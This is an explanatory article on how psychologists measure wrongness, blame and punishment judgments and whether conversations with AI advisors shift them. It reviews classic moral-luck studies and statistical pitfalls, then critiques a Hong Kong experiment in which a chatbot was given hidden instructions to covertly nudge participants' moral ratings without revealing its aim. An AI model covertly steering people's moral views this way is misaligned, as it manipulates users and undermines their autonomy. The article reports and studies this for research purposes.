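# Which parts of moral judgment AI advisors can change: wrongness, blame and punishment

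## Wrongness, blame and punishment: definitions and measurement

Moral judgment is the evaluation of acts, and of the people who commit them, as right or wrong. Psychologists mostly study it by describing a misdeed to people and asking them to rate it. People form several judgments of the same misdeed, so the results depend on which judgment psychologists ask for. Many people now discuss their personal problems with conversational AI systems, so researchers have begun to test which of these judgments such conversations can change, by how much and for how long.

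One of the misdeeds in this research is a manager's promotion of a relative who performs poorly. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, first had 42 people online rate how immoral this was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). People disagreed a good deal, with an average rating of 4.90 and a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average) of 2.33 points.

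Suppose someone gives the promotion a 7 for wrongness, then learns that the company's owner ordered it and would have fired the manager for refusing. The promotion is still unfair to better-qualified colleagues, so the 7 may well stand, but the manager now looks less to blame. Or suppose that nobody pressured him, and he has since admitted what he did, reversed the promotion and returned his bonus. Someone could still think the act just as wrong and the manager just as much at fault, but want nothing further to happen to him. "How wrong was it?", "How much is he to blame?" and "What should happen to him?" are different questions, and experiments confirm that people can answer them differently.

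### The components

A *wrongness judgment* is a rating of how morally bad an act is. Some researchers, including Teng and colleagues, call this "immorality".

A *blame judgment* is about how much a person is at fault, given what they caused, what they intended, what reasons they had and what they could have done instead.

A *punishment judgment* is a judgment of what penalty the person should suffer. Researchers can ask for a number, as Teng and colleagues did with a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 9 (greatest punishment). They can also let people give something up to impose a penalty, for instance some of their own money to reduce someone else's. The second method is the harder test, because people who only give a rating lose nothing by choosing a high number. Teng and colleagues, citing the psychologist Bertram Malle, describe punishment as a separate response that people build on earlier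 judgments of the act and of blame. If that is right, a change in how wrong an act seems may not change the penalty, because the penalty also depends on other considerations.

Studies of AI advice also use two other measures. The first is the *verdict on what to do*, a judgment about a future action, for example whether the manager should promote her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday dilemmas of this kind, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. It separates the option an advisor recommends from the values the advisor cites to justify it, because quite different values can support the same recommendation. The second measure is *moral inclination*, a person's general tendency to reject harm on principle (deontological) or to favour whatever has the best overall outcome (utilitarian). Psychologists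 usually infer it from answers to sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several others.

Each of these five is a *component* of moral judgment. A *dissociation* occurs when something changes one component but does not change another, or changes it reliably less.

### Who consults AI on moral matters

An *AI advisor* is a conversational AI system that discusses or advises on a moral question, whether or not anyone has instructed it to persuade. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's Claude chatbot from March and April 2026. About 6% came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Ethics was one of the smaller of the nine categories for these requests, while health, careers, relationships and money together made up 76%. But questions about relationships are often about who behaved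 badly, so the ethics category surely understates how much moral advice people get.

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of those, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven adult internet users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly asked whether what they were doing was okay and adopted the AI's standards as their own. But in YouGov's *AI* (2026), only 23% of the 1,099 US adult citizens surveyed trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

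### How researchers measure a shift

In the basic procedure, a participant rates a misdeed, talks with the advisor, and rates the same misdeed again. The conversation lasted five minutes in the experiment by Teng and colleagues.

The difference between the two ratings can't yet count as the advisor's doing. People may have had second thoughts anyway, or met worse misdeeds in the meantime and adjusted their use of the scale. So researchers add a control condition, in which people give the same ratings at the same interval without the persuasive conversation. Teng and colleagues had their participants rate some misdeeds before and after a chat about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. The *shift* is what remains after subtraction:

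shift = (after − before, with the advisor) − (after − before, in the control condition)

If ratings fall from 7.0 to 6.2 with the advisor and from 7.0 to 6.9 without, the shift is −0.7 points.

Having a control group chat with a bot about pets controls for the passage of time and any effect of talking to a machine. But thinking about the manager's misdeed for five minutes, alone or with anyone else, might have shifted participants' ratings just as far. To isolate the effect of the advisor's arguments, researchers would need a control group that discusses the same misdeed with a chatbot that takes no side.

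Random assignment means that chance decides who talks with the advisor or, if every participant goes through both conditions, which misdeeds are assigned to each condition. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the advisor might already have been wavering. A follow-up is another rating days or weeks later, with no new conversation. It helps distinguish a lasting change of view from one that fades as participants forget the conversation, or from a wish to be agreeable in the laboratory.

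Since studies use different scales, researchers often report the size of an effect as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (average 1 − average 2) / standard deviation

In a hypothetical study, 200 people are randomly split into two equal groups. The control group rates the manager's act at 7.0 on average and the advisor group at 6.2, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in both groups. This gives d = 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5, which is medium by convention (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 69% of the control group judge the act more harshly than the average member of the advisor group does.

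When the same people rate before and after, researchers sometimes calculate d by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes, rather than that of the ratings. This can make the same change look larger. Suppose that ratings fall by 0.8 points on average and have a standard deviation of 1.6, which gives a d of 0.5. If the changes are fairly uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.8, dividing by that instead gives a d of 1.0. Averaging each person's ratings over several misdeeds can also inflate d, because the averages are less noisy than single ratings. On its own, d is therefore a poor guide to how far anyone's opinion moved, and the change in scale points is worth checking too.

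### How much ratings vary when nobody intervenes

People often change their moral ratings when asked to judge the same case again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas on a 7-point scale, and again 6 to 8 days later. The correlation between first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. On average across the dilemmas, 49% of ratings changed, and the changed ratings moved by 1.93 points. In 14% of cases, people crossed the midpoint, from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse.

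Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought participants back for a third round to check whether those who had changed their judgments had done so for good reasons after thinking it over. They found little sign of this. The changes mostly didn't last, and participants who had shifted once were more likely to shift again. Only 16% of participants reported changing their mind about any dilemma through thinking or discussion, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changes.

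People answer moral questions less consistently when the cases are harder. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, individuals in the larger of the two studies gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. When people disagreed with one another, individuals departed from their own usual answer in around 10–18% of cases across both studies. Researchers who study persuasion tend to pick misdeeds of middling wrongness, because ratings can then move in both directions, but those are plausibly the cases on which ratings are least steady even without persuasion.

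Instability of this sort doesn't by itself shift the average rating much in a large group, because some people's ratings rise while others' fall, and most of the changes cancel out. They cancel less completely in a small group. The figures from Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points for the change in a single rating, so the average change among 50 people judging one dilemma would typically differ from zero by about 0.2 points by chance. But both of these studies measured verdicts on what to do, and ratings of wrongness, blame or punishment could be more or less stable.

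### Regression to the mean

The cancelling stops working when the advisor's direction depends on the first rating. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues built argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was above 5, and for strictness when it was below 5. Any rating reflects both settled opinion and chance influences, such as mood, haste or a detail that happened to stand out. Very high ratings are disproportionately ones that chance pushed up. These influences will probably be different the next time, so very high ratings tend to fall and, for the same reason, very low ratings tend to rise. This effect is called *regression to the mean*. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) gives the example of students who score in the top 10% on a test. They will do worse on average on a retest, because their first scores were partly due to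 luck.

The size of the effect follows from the correlation between the two ratings. If the average and the spread stay the same, then on the usual straight-line prediction

expected second rating = average + correlation × (first rating − average)

If the average is 5 on a 9-point scale and the correlation of 0.66 applies, people who first answered 8 will average about 7.0 the second time, and people who first answered 2 will average about 3.0. Both groups move about one point toward the average without a chatbot, which is the same change we would expect from a chatbot that moderates people's judgments.

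Yu and Chen produced the illusion in a laboratory. They had 13 students rate the attractiveness of 280 faces, and told them that the average rating by 200 other students was on the screen but that they would not be able to see it. A computer set these invisible averages above, below or equal to each student's own rating. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again. By the analysis then in use, they had conformed to the invisible averages (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in a thousand times). When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the apparent conformity disappeared. The sample was tiny, but students cannot conform to ratings they have never seen, so even this one result is enough to discredit the analysis.

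Yu and Chen recommend three remedies: matching on first ratings, including the first rating in the statistical model, or using a control group. If researchers pool all the control group's ratings, falls in the high ones and rises in the low ones can cancel out and leave the average flat. They therefore have to split the control ratings at the same point where the advisor changes direction. Teng and colleagues did this in a supplementary analysis. Control ratings that started above 5 held steady across the five-minute chat but fell between the end of the session and the follow-up two weeks later, although nobody had argued with the participants about those misdeeds.

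### How long the influence of other people lasts

A shift that lasts two weeks should be compared with how long ordinary human influence lasts. The usual reference point is *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014). Yu also made the case about regression to the mean, and this experiment controlled for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*. Chinese college students rated 280 faces on an 8-point scale. After each rating they saw the supposed average from 200 other students, which matched their own rating a quarter of the time and was otherwise 1 to 3 points higher or lower. They rated the faces again after 1 day, 3 days, 7 days or 3 months. Their ratings had moved towards the group's at 1 and 3 days, but showed no sign of influence at 7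 days or 3 months.

Teng and colleagues compare their two-week follow-up with this limit and suggest that influence by AI may outlast influence by people. The comparison is loose. The students rated faces, not misdeeds, and all they got from other people was a number, one of 280 they saw in a sitting. Nobody gave them a reason or answered an objection. A fairer baseline would be a person who spends the same five minutes making the same case about the manager.

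## Experiments that separated the three judgments

Psychologists separated judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment long before their studies used chatbots. They mostly did this by changing one fact in a story, such as what the wrongdoer knew or whether anyone was hurt, and checking which ratings changed. An AI advisor that argues for leniency appeals to the same kinds of fact, so the results suggest which arguments should affect which ratings.

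### Equal carelessness, unequal damage

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink beer in a bar and then drive home on icy roads. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison.

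The two men took the same risk, and neither wanted to harm anyone. Someone who judges the wrongness of their driving by their state of mind should give both the same rating, say 6 out of 7. Yet few people would fine Peter only $250 or send Hal to prison for hitting a tree. Blame is harder to predict. One person might say that both men are equally to blame for driving drunk, another that only Peter is to blame for a death. Philosophers use the term *moral luck* for cases like this, in which people judge someone partly by an outcome the person didn't control.

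To find out which facts affect which judgments, Cushman wrote stories that independently varied three things: whether the person believed the act would cause harm, whether they wanted it to, and whether it did. In one story, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. She either believes or doesn't believe that the heat will burn her partner's hand, and she either wants that or only wants to join the metal. Her partner is either burned or lets go in time. Each story had eight versions, and there were eight different settings, making 64 stories in total. Each participant read eight of them and answered one question about each on a 7-point scale. Four groups of 160 people rated, respectively, how wrong the behaviour was, how much blame the person deserved, how permissible the behaviour was, and how much punishment should follow.

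Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the stories' average ratings, within each setting, came from each fact:

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The percentages exaggerate the contrasts on the rating scale because they grow with the square of the difference in ratings. Based on their square roots, changing what the person believed moved the average wrongness rating about 4.5 times as far as changing the outcome did. The ratio was about 1.5 for blame and about 1.4 for punishment. Outcome therefore had some effect on wrongness, but it mattered far more for blame and punishment.

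Judgments of wrongness and blame differed most for failed attempts. When Jenny meant to burn her partner but the partner let go in time, the lack of harm lowered blame more than wrongness. Accidental harm, which Jenny had neither expected nor wanted, raised blame more than wrongness. Punishment differed from wrongness in the same two ways.

People also use "blame" for plain causes, as when they blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, and that alone could make outcomes affect the blame ratings. But Cushman points out that nobody uses "punish" in that sense, and outcome explained about as much of the variation in punishment as in blame. He later found a similar pattern in children, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study examines development of perception of morality* (2013). He told them about one character who takes an apple by accident and another who tries to steal one and fails. Even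 the older children gave more weight to intent when deciding who was naughty than when deciding who deserved punishment.

### When something else causes the harm

In a third experiment, Cushman rewrote the harmless versions so that the harm happened anyway. Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up a different hot piece and is burned. Whether Jenny had caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness. Participants also gave much less blame and punishment than the earlier groups had. This is odd, because if Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, she has done the same thing whether or not something else burns the partner a moment later.

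A fourth experiment tested the effect with a single story. A runner called Brown sprinkles poppy seeds on the salad of his rival, Smith, in the false belief that Smith has a fatal allergy to them. In one version, Smith is fine. In the other, the salad also contains hazelnuts, to which Smith is allergic, and he dies. Of the 200 people who read that Smith was fine, 19.5% gave Brown no prison time. Of the 200 who read that Smith died from the hazelnuts, 34.5% gave him none. When Cushman repeated the experiment with 100 people per version, the gap was larger, at 16% against 45%. Among those who sent Brown to prison, the sentences did not differ detectably between the versions.

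Cushman explains this with two mental processes. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, while the other starts from an action and examines what the person believed and wanted. Judgments of wrongness rely on the second process, whereas judgments of blame and punishment draw on both. In the hazelnut story, some people stop looking for a cause when they reach the hazelnuts, so they never weigh Brown's attempt at murder. The all-or-nothing pattern comes from one pair of stories, so Cushman is cautious about it. But it suggests that a person can reduce a wrongdoer's blame and punishment just by drawing attention to another cause of the harm.

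### How people arrive at blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, break the process down further. In their account, which they call the path model, people deal with a series of questions in a typical order. Applied to the manager who promoted a relative, it goes like this:

1. People notice that something has broken a norm: a weak performer has got a promotion ahead of better colleagues.
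2. They consider whether a person caused it. If it was a computer error, they may be angry, but they have nobody to blame.
3. If the manager caused it, they consider whether he did so intentionally.
4. If he did, they look at his reasons. Wanting to please his family makes things worse for him, while a threat from the owner makes them better.
5. If he didn't, perhaps because he signed a list without noticing her name, they consider whether he should have prevented it and whether he could have.

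The questions about reasons and about prevention are on different branches, so nobody needs to answer both. People can also skip questions they already know the answer to. For instance, someone who hears the manager's reasons can conclude that he acted intentionally.

Malle and colleagues think that people judge blame this way because blaming someone is also a social act that can do harm, so others expect grounds for it. We accept it when someone calls an act "just wrong" and can't explain why, but "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why" sounds unreasonable. The grounds people would have to give are the facts about cause, intention and prevention.

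In a later review, *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) argues that outcomes affect blame more than wrongness because the two judgments are about different things, a simpler explanation than Cushman's. People call an intentional action wrong, but they blame a person, and they can blame that person for an action, an accident or its consequences. It is natural to ask "How much blame does she deserve for what happened?", but "How wrong was what happened?" sounds odd, and Malle found no example of it in a billion-word collection of American English. Malle also reports that people look for information in roughly the order of the path model, and that they revise their blame within about two and a half seconds of learning a relevant fact. They show no sign of anchoring, the common tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. If so, an advisor with a relevant fact to offer should be able to change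 blame quite easily.

Other psychologists doubt that the process is so orderly. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, suggests that judgments of blame and cause may affect each other repeatedly. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to people who blame victims as a possible exception to the standard models. Mark Alicke has proposed that people react to a misdeed first and then interpret the facts to support their reaction. If he is right, someone who already dislikes the manager would explain away a mitigating fact instead of revising their blame. Malle considers the evidence for Alicke's proposal indirect, but accepts that people's wishes can distort every step, especially when they have to imagine what someone could have known or done.

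Malle doesn't count punishment as a moral judgment in the full sense. Studies in which people recommend penalties suggest that facts about a misdeed affect the penalty by changing how much people blame the offender. But the penalty also depends on what else people can do. In experiments with money, people who can send an unfair player a note of disapproval take less money from that player. When people can compensate the victim instead, many prefer that to punishing the offender. And when researchers offered people a chance to punish an unfair player later, about 40% said they would take it, but far fewer did. These differences in punishment can arise without anyone changing their mind about how bad the unfair player's behaviour was.

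### Changing punishment by stimulating the brain

Buckholtz, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *From Blame to Punishment*, changed people's punishment ratings without giving them new facts or arguments. They used repeated magnetic pulses to briefly dampen activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, at one of the universities involved, reports that 66 volunteers took part, half of whom received only sham stimulation. The volunteers judged descriptions of crimes that varied in how much harm the offender had done and how responsible the offender was for it. They rated blame and punishment in separate sessions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pinpointing punishment* (2015).

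The volunteers who received real stimulation chose lighter punishments, but their blame ratings were no different. Brain scans also showed that the region was active specifically when people decided on punishment. Buckholtz and colleagues infer from a statistical model of the choices that the region helps people combine the offender's culpability and the amount of harm to set a penalty.

Buckholtz himself called the effect "quite modest" in a Medical Xpress report (2015) and dismissed any suggestion of using it in court. Blame ratings did not change, but a simple comparison of two groups of 33 would detect a small effect (d = 0.3) only about a quarter of the time. It is therefore safer to conclude that stimulation affected blame less than it affected punishment than to conclude that it had no effect on blame.

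Related experiments give some support. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation*, a 2021 review, describes studies in which disrupting the same region on the right side made people less willing to pay to punish someone who had treated them unfairly, though they judged the treatment just as unfair. Reluctance to spend money may not be the whole explanation, because *Brain stimulation reveals distinct motives underlying reciprocal punishment and reward* (2022) found that people who had received a greedy offer punished less under stimulation even when punishing was free. But the direction of the effect varies. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which reducing activity on the right side made people punish their critics more.

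### The dispute over moral luck

The brain studies grouped blame with wrongness and separated both from punishment, while Cushman had found that blame judgments behave like punishment judgments. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, argue that Cushman's grouping depends on how researchers ask the questions.

The experiment used two stories about carelessness. In one, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone, and returns to find him either dead in the water or standing where she left him. In the other, a toymaker doesn't test paint bought from a company that has had problems with lead, and either three children die or the paint turns out to be fine. Some participants read only one ending, and for them the table shows the effect of the bad ending on ratings, as Cohen's d. Others read both, and for them it shows the share who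 rated the lucky and the unlucky person the same.

| Judgment | d, bath | d, toymaker | Same rating, bath | Same rating, toymaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.36 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.33 | 87% | 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 1.07 | 64% | 55% |

People who read only one ending judged the unlucky person more harshly on all three questions. When people could compare the two endings, the great majority judged the lucky and the unlucky person alike on wrongness and blame, but 36% in the bath case and 45% in the toymaker case still gave them different punishments.

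Kneer and Machery attribute much of the effect of outcome to perceived risk. In an experiment with the bath story, people who read that the boy had died put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that he was fine. They were also more inclined to say that the mother should have seen the danger, although they did not think she had known more. In the toymaker study, once Kneer and Machery accounted for judgments of risk and carelessness, the outcome had no detectable effect of its own on wrongness or blame, but it still affected punishment. They regard the inflated risk as hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was always likely to happen. They acknowledge that people may instead have been reasoning sensibly, since an accident is some evidence that the danger was high. They can't tell from their statistics which explanation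 is right, or even whether people judged the risk before they judged the mother.

Kneer and Machery report a reply from Cushman about the wording. He had asked how much "blame" a person deserved, whereas they asked how "blameworthy" the person was, and unpublished results from several researchers suggested that outcomes affect answers about "blame" more. Their question also differed in asking how blameworthy the mother was *for leaving her son alone*, which directs people to the act and away from the death. If Malle is right that wrongness and blame normally concern different things, this wording would bring the two judgments closer together. But the punishment question ended the same way, and people's answers still depended heavily on whether the boy had died. Kneer and Machery also tested only carelessness, so their bath and toymaker cases don't cover deliberate attempts that failed, where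 blame and wrongness differed most in Cushman's experiments.

More recent work supports treating punishment as a special case. Nobes (2023) used stories about someone who confronts a suspected intruder. How negligent this person seemed substantially affected judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment. In the second experiment, which had 241 participants and a sharper contrast between a harmed and an unharmed intruder, the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) still reports Cushman's finding that wrongness depends mainly on what the person believed and wanted, but adds that people sometimes reason backwards from a bad outcome to a bad state of mind. The difference between wrongness and punishment therefore looks solid, while how blame compares with them depends on the case and the question asked.

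### Predictions for an AI advisor

An advisor can point out facts that people have overlooked, or argue that some facts should count for more or less, but it usually can't change the facts of a misdeed. The predictions below assume that people respond to such advice roughly as they respond to different facts in a story. None of these experiments tested that assumption. In the table, the advisor argues for leniency towards the manager who promoted a relative.

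| The advisor argues that ... | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| he sincerely expected her to do the job well (intention) | falls | falls | falls |
| the owner would have fired him for refusing (reasons) | falls a little, if at all | falls | falls |
| hardly anyone lost out (harm) | hardly changes | may fall, depending on the wording | falls |
| a penalty would deter nobody, and he has already put things right (purpose of the penalty) | no change | no change | falls |
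| there is nothing bad about favouring relatives (the norm) | falls | falls | falls, but less |

Arguments about intention should have the broadest effect. In Cushman's experiments, belief and desire together explained 83% of the variation in wrongness judgments, 63% in blame and 68% in punishment. If people lowered the penalty but not their wrongness ratings after an advisor convinced them that the manager had meant well, that would count against Cushman's account.

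The effect of an advisor's claim about harm depends on whether it concerns the outcome or the risk. Saying that little harm resulted should mainly lower punishment ratings. The results of Kneer and Machery imply that saying nobody could have expected any harm should lower ratings of wrongness, blame and punishment. An advisor could also ask people to imagine the same act with a luckier ending. This should bring their wrongness and blame ratings for the two endings close together, but many would still want a heavier penalty for the unlucky person.

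Arguments about the purpose of a penalty provide the cleanest test, because they give people no reason to think better of the act or of the manager. Researchers would need to compare the shifts in punishment and wrongness directly, since the first can be statistically significant and the second not, even when they are almost the same size.

In the path model, an argument about the norm itself affects the first step, the judgment of wrongness. If people come to think that favouring relatives is less bad, they have less reason to blame or punish the manager. Part of the shift in wrongness, but not all of it, should therefore carry over to punishment. The experiment by Teng and colleagues measured both wrongness and punishment, so it allows a first check of this prediction.

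## The Hong Kong study of wrongness and punishment ratings

Teng and colleagues, a team led from the University of Hong Kong, had people rate how wrong a misdeed was and how much punishment it deserved, before and after a chatbot tried to change their minds. They conclude that a five-minute conversation changed wrongness ratings for at least two weeks but did not affect punishment ratings. That would be a dissociation between the two judgments, which the earlier experiments on outcomes and moral luck make plausible. However, their results provide good evidence that wrongness ratings changed immediately, weaker evidence that the change lasted, and almost no evidence that the chatbot affected wrongness and punishment ratings differently.

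### The misdeeds

To find misdeeds of middling wrongness, Teng and colleagues drew 100 short descriptions from a standard collection, translated them into Mandarin, and dropped those that seemed ambiguous in the local culture. In an online pilot, 42 people rated the remaining 80 for wrongness and rated their confidence in each judgment, both from 1 to 9. Teng and colleagues kept eight misdeeds that were close to the average on both scales.

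| Misdeed | Wrongness | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A judge takes a criminal case although the defendant is a friend | 4.57 | 3.57 |
| A man loudly tells his wife that her dinner tastes awful | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| A very drunk woman makes out with several strangers on a bus | 4.64 | 5.45 |
| A father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him | 4.78 | 5.44 |
| A teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep | 4.85 | 4.69 |
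| A player passes the ball only to his close friends | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| A manager promotes a relative who performs poorly | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| A student says in class that her professor is a fool | 4.90 | 4.30 |

People disagreed about these cases and weren't very sure of their own answers, so the cases are useful for detecting persuasion but a poor guide to how much a chatbot could change a firm conviction. Teng and colleagues warn in their abstract about manipulation of "foundational moral values", but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from people thinking somewhat worse of a player who passes only to his friends. At the follow-up, participants rated only the same eight misdeeds, so even if someone had become stricter about the manager, we don't know whether they had become stricter about favouritism in general.

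### The conversations

The main experiment had 53 participants, who were about 23 years old on average and mostly educated to bachelor's or master's level. Teng and colleagues excluded psychology students, who might have guessed the experiment's purpose. Each participant went through eight rounds in random order. In each round, they read about one misdeed and had 13 seconds to rate its wrongness, then 8 seconds to rate the punishment the wrongdoer deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and gave both ratings again. They discussed the misdeed in four rounds and a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs, in the other four.

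Participants spoke aloud and the chatbot answered in writing, so its tone of voice could not sway them. The experimenter didn't understand Chinese, the language of the conversations, and made this clear to participants. This was a sensible precaution, because people may change their answers just because they think an experimenter is judging them. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of the 53 participants rated all eight misdeeds again online.

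The chatbot ran on Doubao 1.5 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Its hidden instructions told it to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and to subtly influence the participant's wrongness rating, which it received at the start. It had to push ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up, and at exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. It was told not to reveal the direction or ask anyone to change a rating.

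The chatbot had instructions to follow a cycle in the conversation. It would first restate the misdeed in neutral terms, ask the participant to do the same, and then ask for the reasons behind their rating. Next it would offer a comparison, one or two commonsense principles, and a few considerations that favoured its own direction. It would end by summarising where they agreed and differed and asking an open question to keep the participant talking.

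To make people stricter, the chatbot was to raise foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences, the duties that come with a role, the number of people affected and the alternatives the wrongdoer had neglected. If someone had given the manager a 3, it might ask what the manager owed the better-qualified staff. To make people more lenient, it was to raise motives, pressure, missing information, whether the consequences were reversible, how the wrongdoer or the institution could put things right, and proportionality. If someone had given the manager an 8, it might ask whether the manager's family had pressured him, or whether the company could still review the promotion.

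### Results

Average ratings changed as follows:

| Direction and rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, wrongness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Stricter, punishment | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| More lenient, wrongness | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| More lenient, punishment | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Control, punishment | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

The punishment averages come from only 26 people. The other 21 who returned for the follow-up had never rated a discussed misdeed below 5, so they had no ratings for the stricter direction. Teng and colleagues analysed wrongness in the same way, so the wrongness averages presumably come from the same 26 people.

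Wrongness ratings rose by 1.25 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by 0.39 points when it argued for leniency. At the follow-up, ratings were 1.48 points above their starting level after the arguments for strictness and 0.52 points below it after the arguments for leniency. Teng and colleagues report that the increases and decreases were statistically significant at both times, and that the control ratings did not change.

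Punishment ratings moved in the same directions as wrongness ratings. The increase was 0.71 points immediately and 1.02 points after two weeks, and the decrease was 0.17 points immediately and 0.29 points after two weeks. These changes were 43% to 69% as large as those in wrongness ratings, depending on the direction and the time. The control ratings for punishment changed by less than 0.1 points, so subtracting those changes makes little difference.

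Teng and colleagues ran several tests on the punishment ratings:

| Test on punishment ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter, more lenient and control: different changes over time? (26 people) | Yes, p = 0.001 |
| Stricter: before against just after | Not significant |
| Stricter: before against two weeks later | Significant, p = 0.039 |
| More lenient: before against either later rating | Not significant |
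| More lenient against control over time (47 people) | Not significant, p = 0.185 |
| Both directions combined against control, just after | Significant, p = 0.026 |
| Both directions combined against control, two weeks later | Not significant, p = 0.624 |

Teng and colleagues say in their abstract that the effects "did not extend to punishment". But three of these tests were positive, and in the supplement they interpret the p = 0.026 result as showing that the persuasive chatbot shifted punishment more than the control chatbot did. They also conclude there, more cautiously than in the abstract, that the chatbot "did not robustly change" punishment.

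The results are also inconsistent about timing. With both directions combined, punishment ratings changed immediately, but there was no detectable change two weeks later. In the stricter direction alone, there was no detectable change at first, but there was a significant one after two weeks. It's hard to think of a psychological process that would produce both patterns. A modest effect and noisy ratings could easily produce them, because chance would then partly determine which tests were significant.

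### "Significant here, not there"

Even if every test on punishment had found no significant effect, that wouldn't show that the chatbot affected punishment less than wrongness. Gelman and Stern made this point in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), and Born (2019), in *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, turns their numbers into a classroom example about two drugs for mice with a nerve disease. Drug A lets the mice stay on a rotating rod for 25 seconds longer, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 10 seconds. Drug B adds 10 seconds, with the same standard error. Drug A's effect is significant (p = 0.012) and drug B's isn't (p = 0.32), and most students vote that drug A is better.

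But what matters for that vote is the difference between the drugs, which is 15 seconds. Both estimates contain chance error, so the error in the difference is larger than in either of them:

standard error of the difference = √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

A difference of 15 with a standard error of 14 is not unusual (p = 0.29). Drug A may well be better, but the experiment provides little evidence that it is.

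This mistake is very common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles stated that something affected males and females differently. In 111 of them, researchers had tested each sex separately and inferred a difference because the result was significant in only one. Only 48 articles included a direct comparison of the sexes that supported the title.

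Teng and colleagues make the same inference about wrongness and punishment. They tested each rating separately and wrote that the punishment results "diverged from the pattern observed for immoral ratings", but they report no test comparing the two. Such a test would have been easy because the same people gave both ratings at the same times. The researchers could have subtracted each person's change in punishment from their change in wrongness and checked whether the average difference was reliably above zero.

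They make the same mistake when they conclude that the influence on punishment did not last. For the combined test, they converted each change into a proportion of the first rating and counted it as positive if it was in the chatbot's direction. The persuasive chatbot's advantage over the control was 0.099 immediately and 0.033 after two weeks. The reported test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of about −0.10 to 0.17 for the follow-up, which includes both zero and the full immediate effect. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against treating a result like this as evidence of no effect, since it could equally mean that the study wasn't sensitive enough.

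On this proportional measure, the average immediate change was larger for punishment (0.127) than for wrongness (0.087). That doesn't show that punishment ratings moved more, because a few people with very low first ratings can dominate the average. A rise from 2 to 3 counts as 0.50, while a fall from 8 to 7 counts as 0.125.

The measure also treats the control rounds differently. Suppose that in both conditions one rating drifts from 8 to 7 and another from 2 to 3, without any persuasion. The average is 0.31 after a persuasive conversation, where both changes count as successes, but 0.19 in the control rounds, where the fall counts as negative. Ordinary drift towards the middle would therefore look like persuasion. This weakens the p = 0.026 result for punishment, although five minutes leaves little time for drift.

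### The effect sizes

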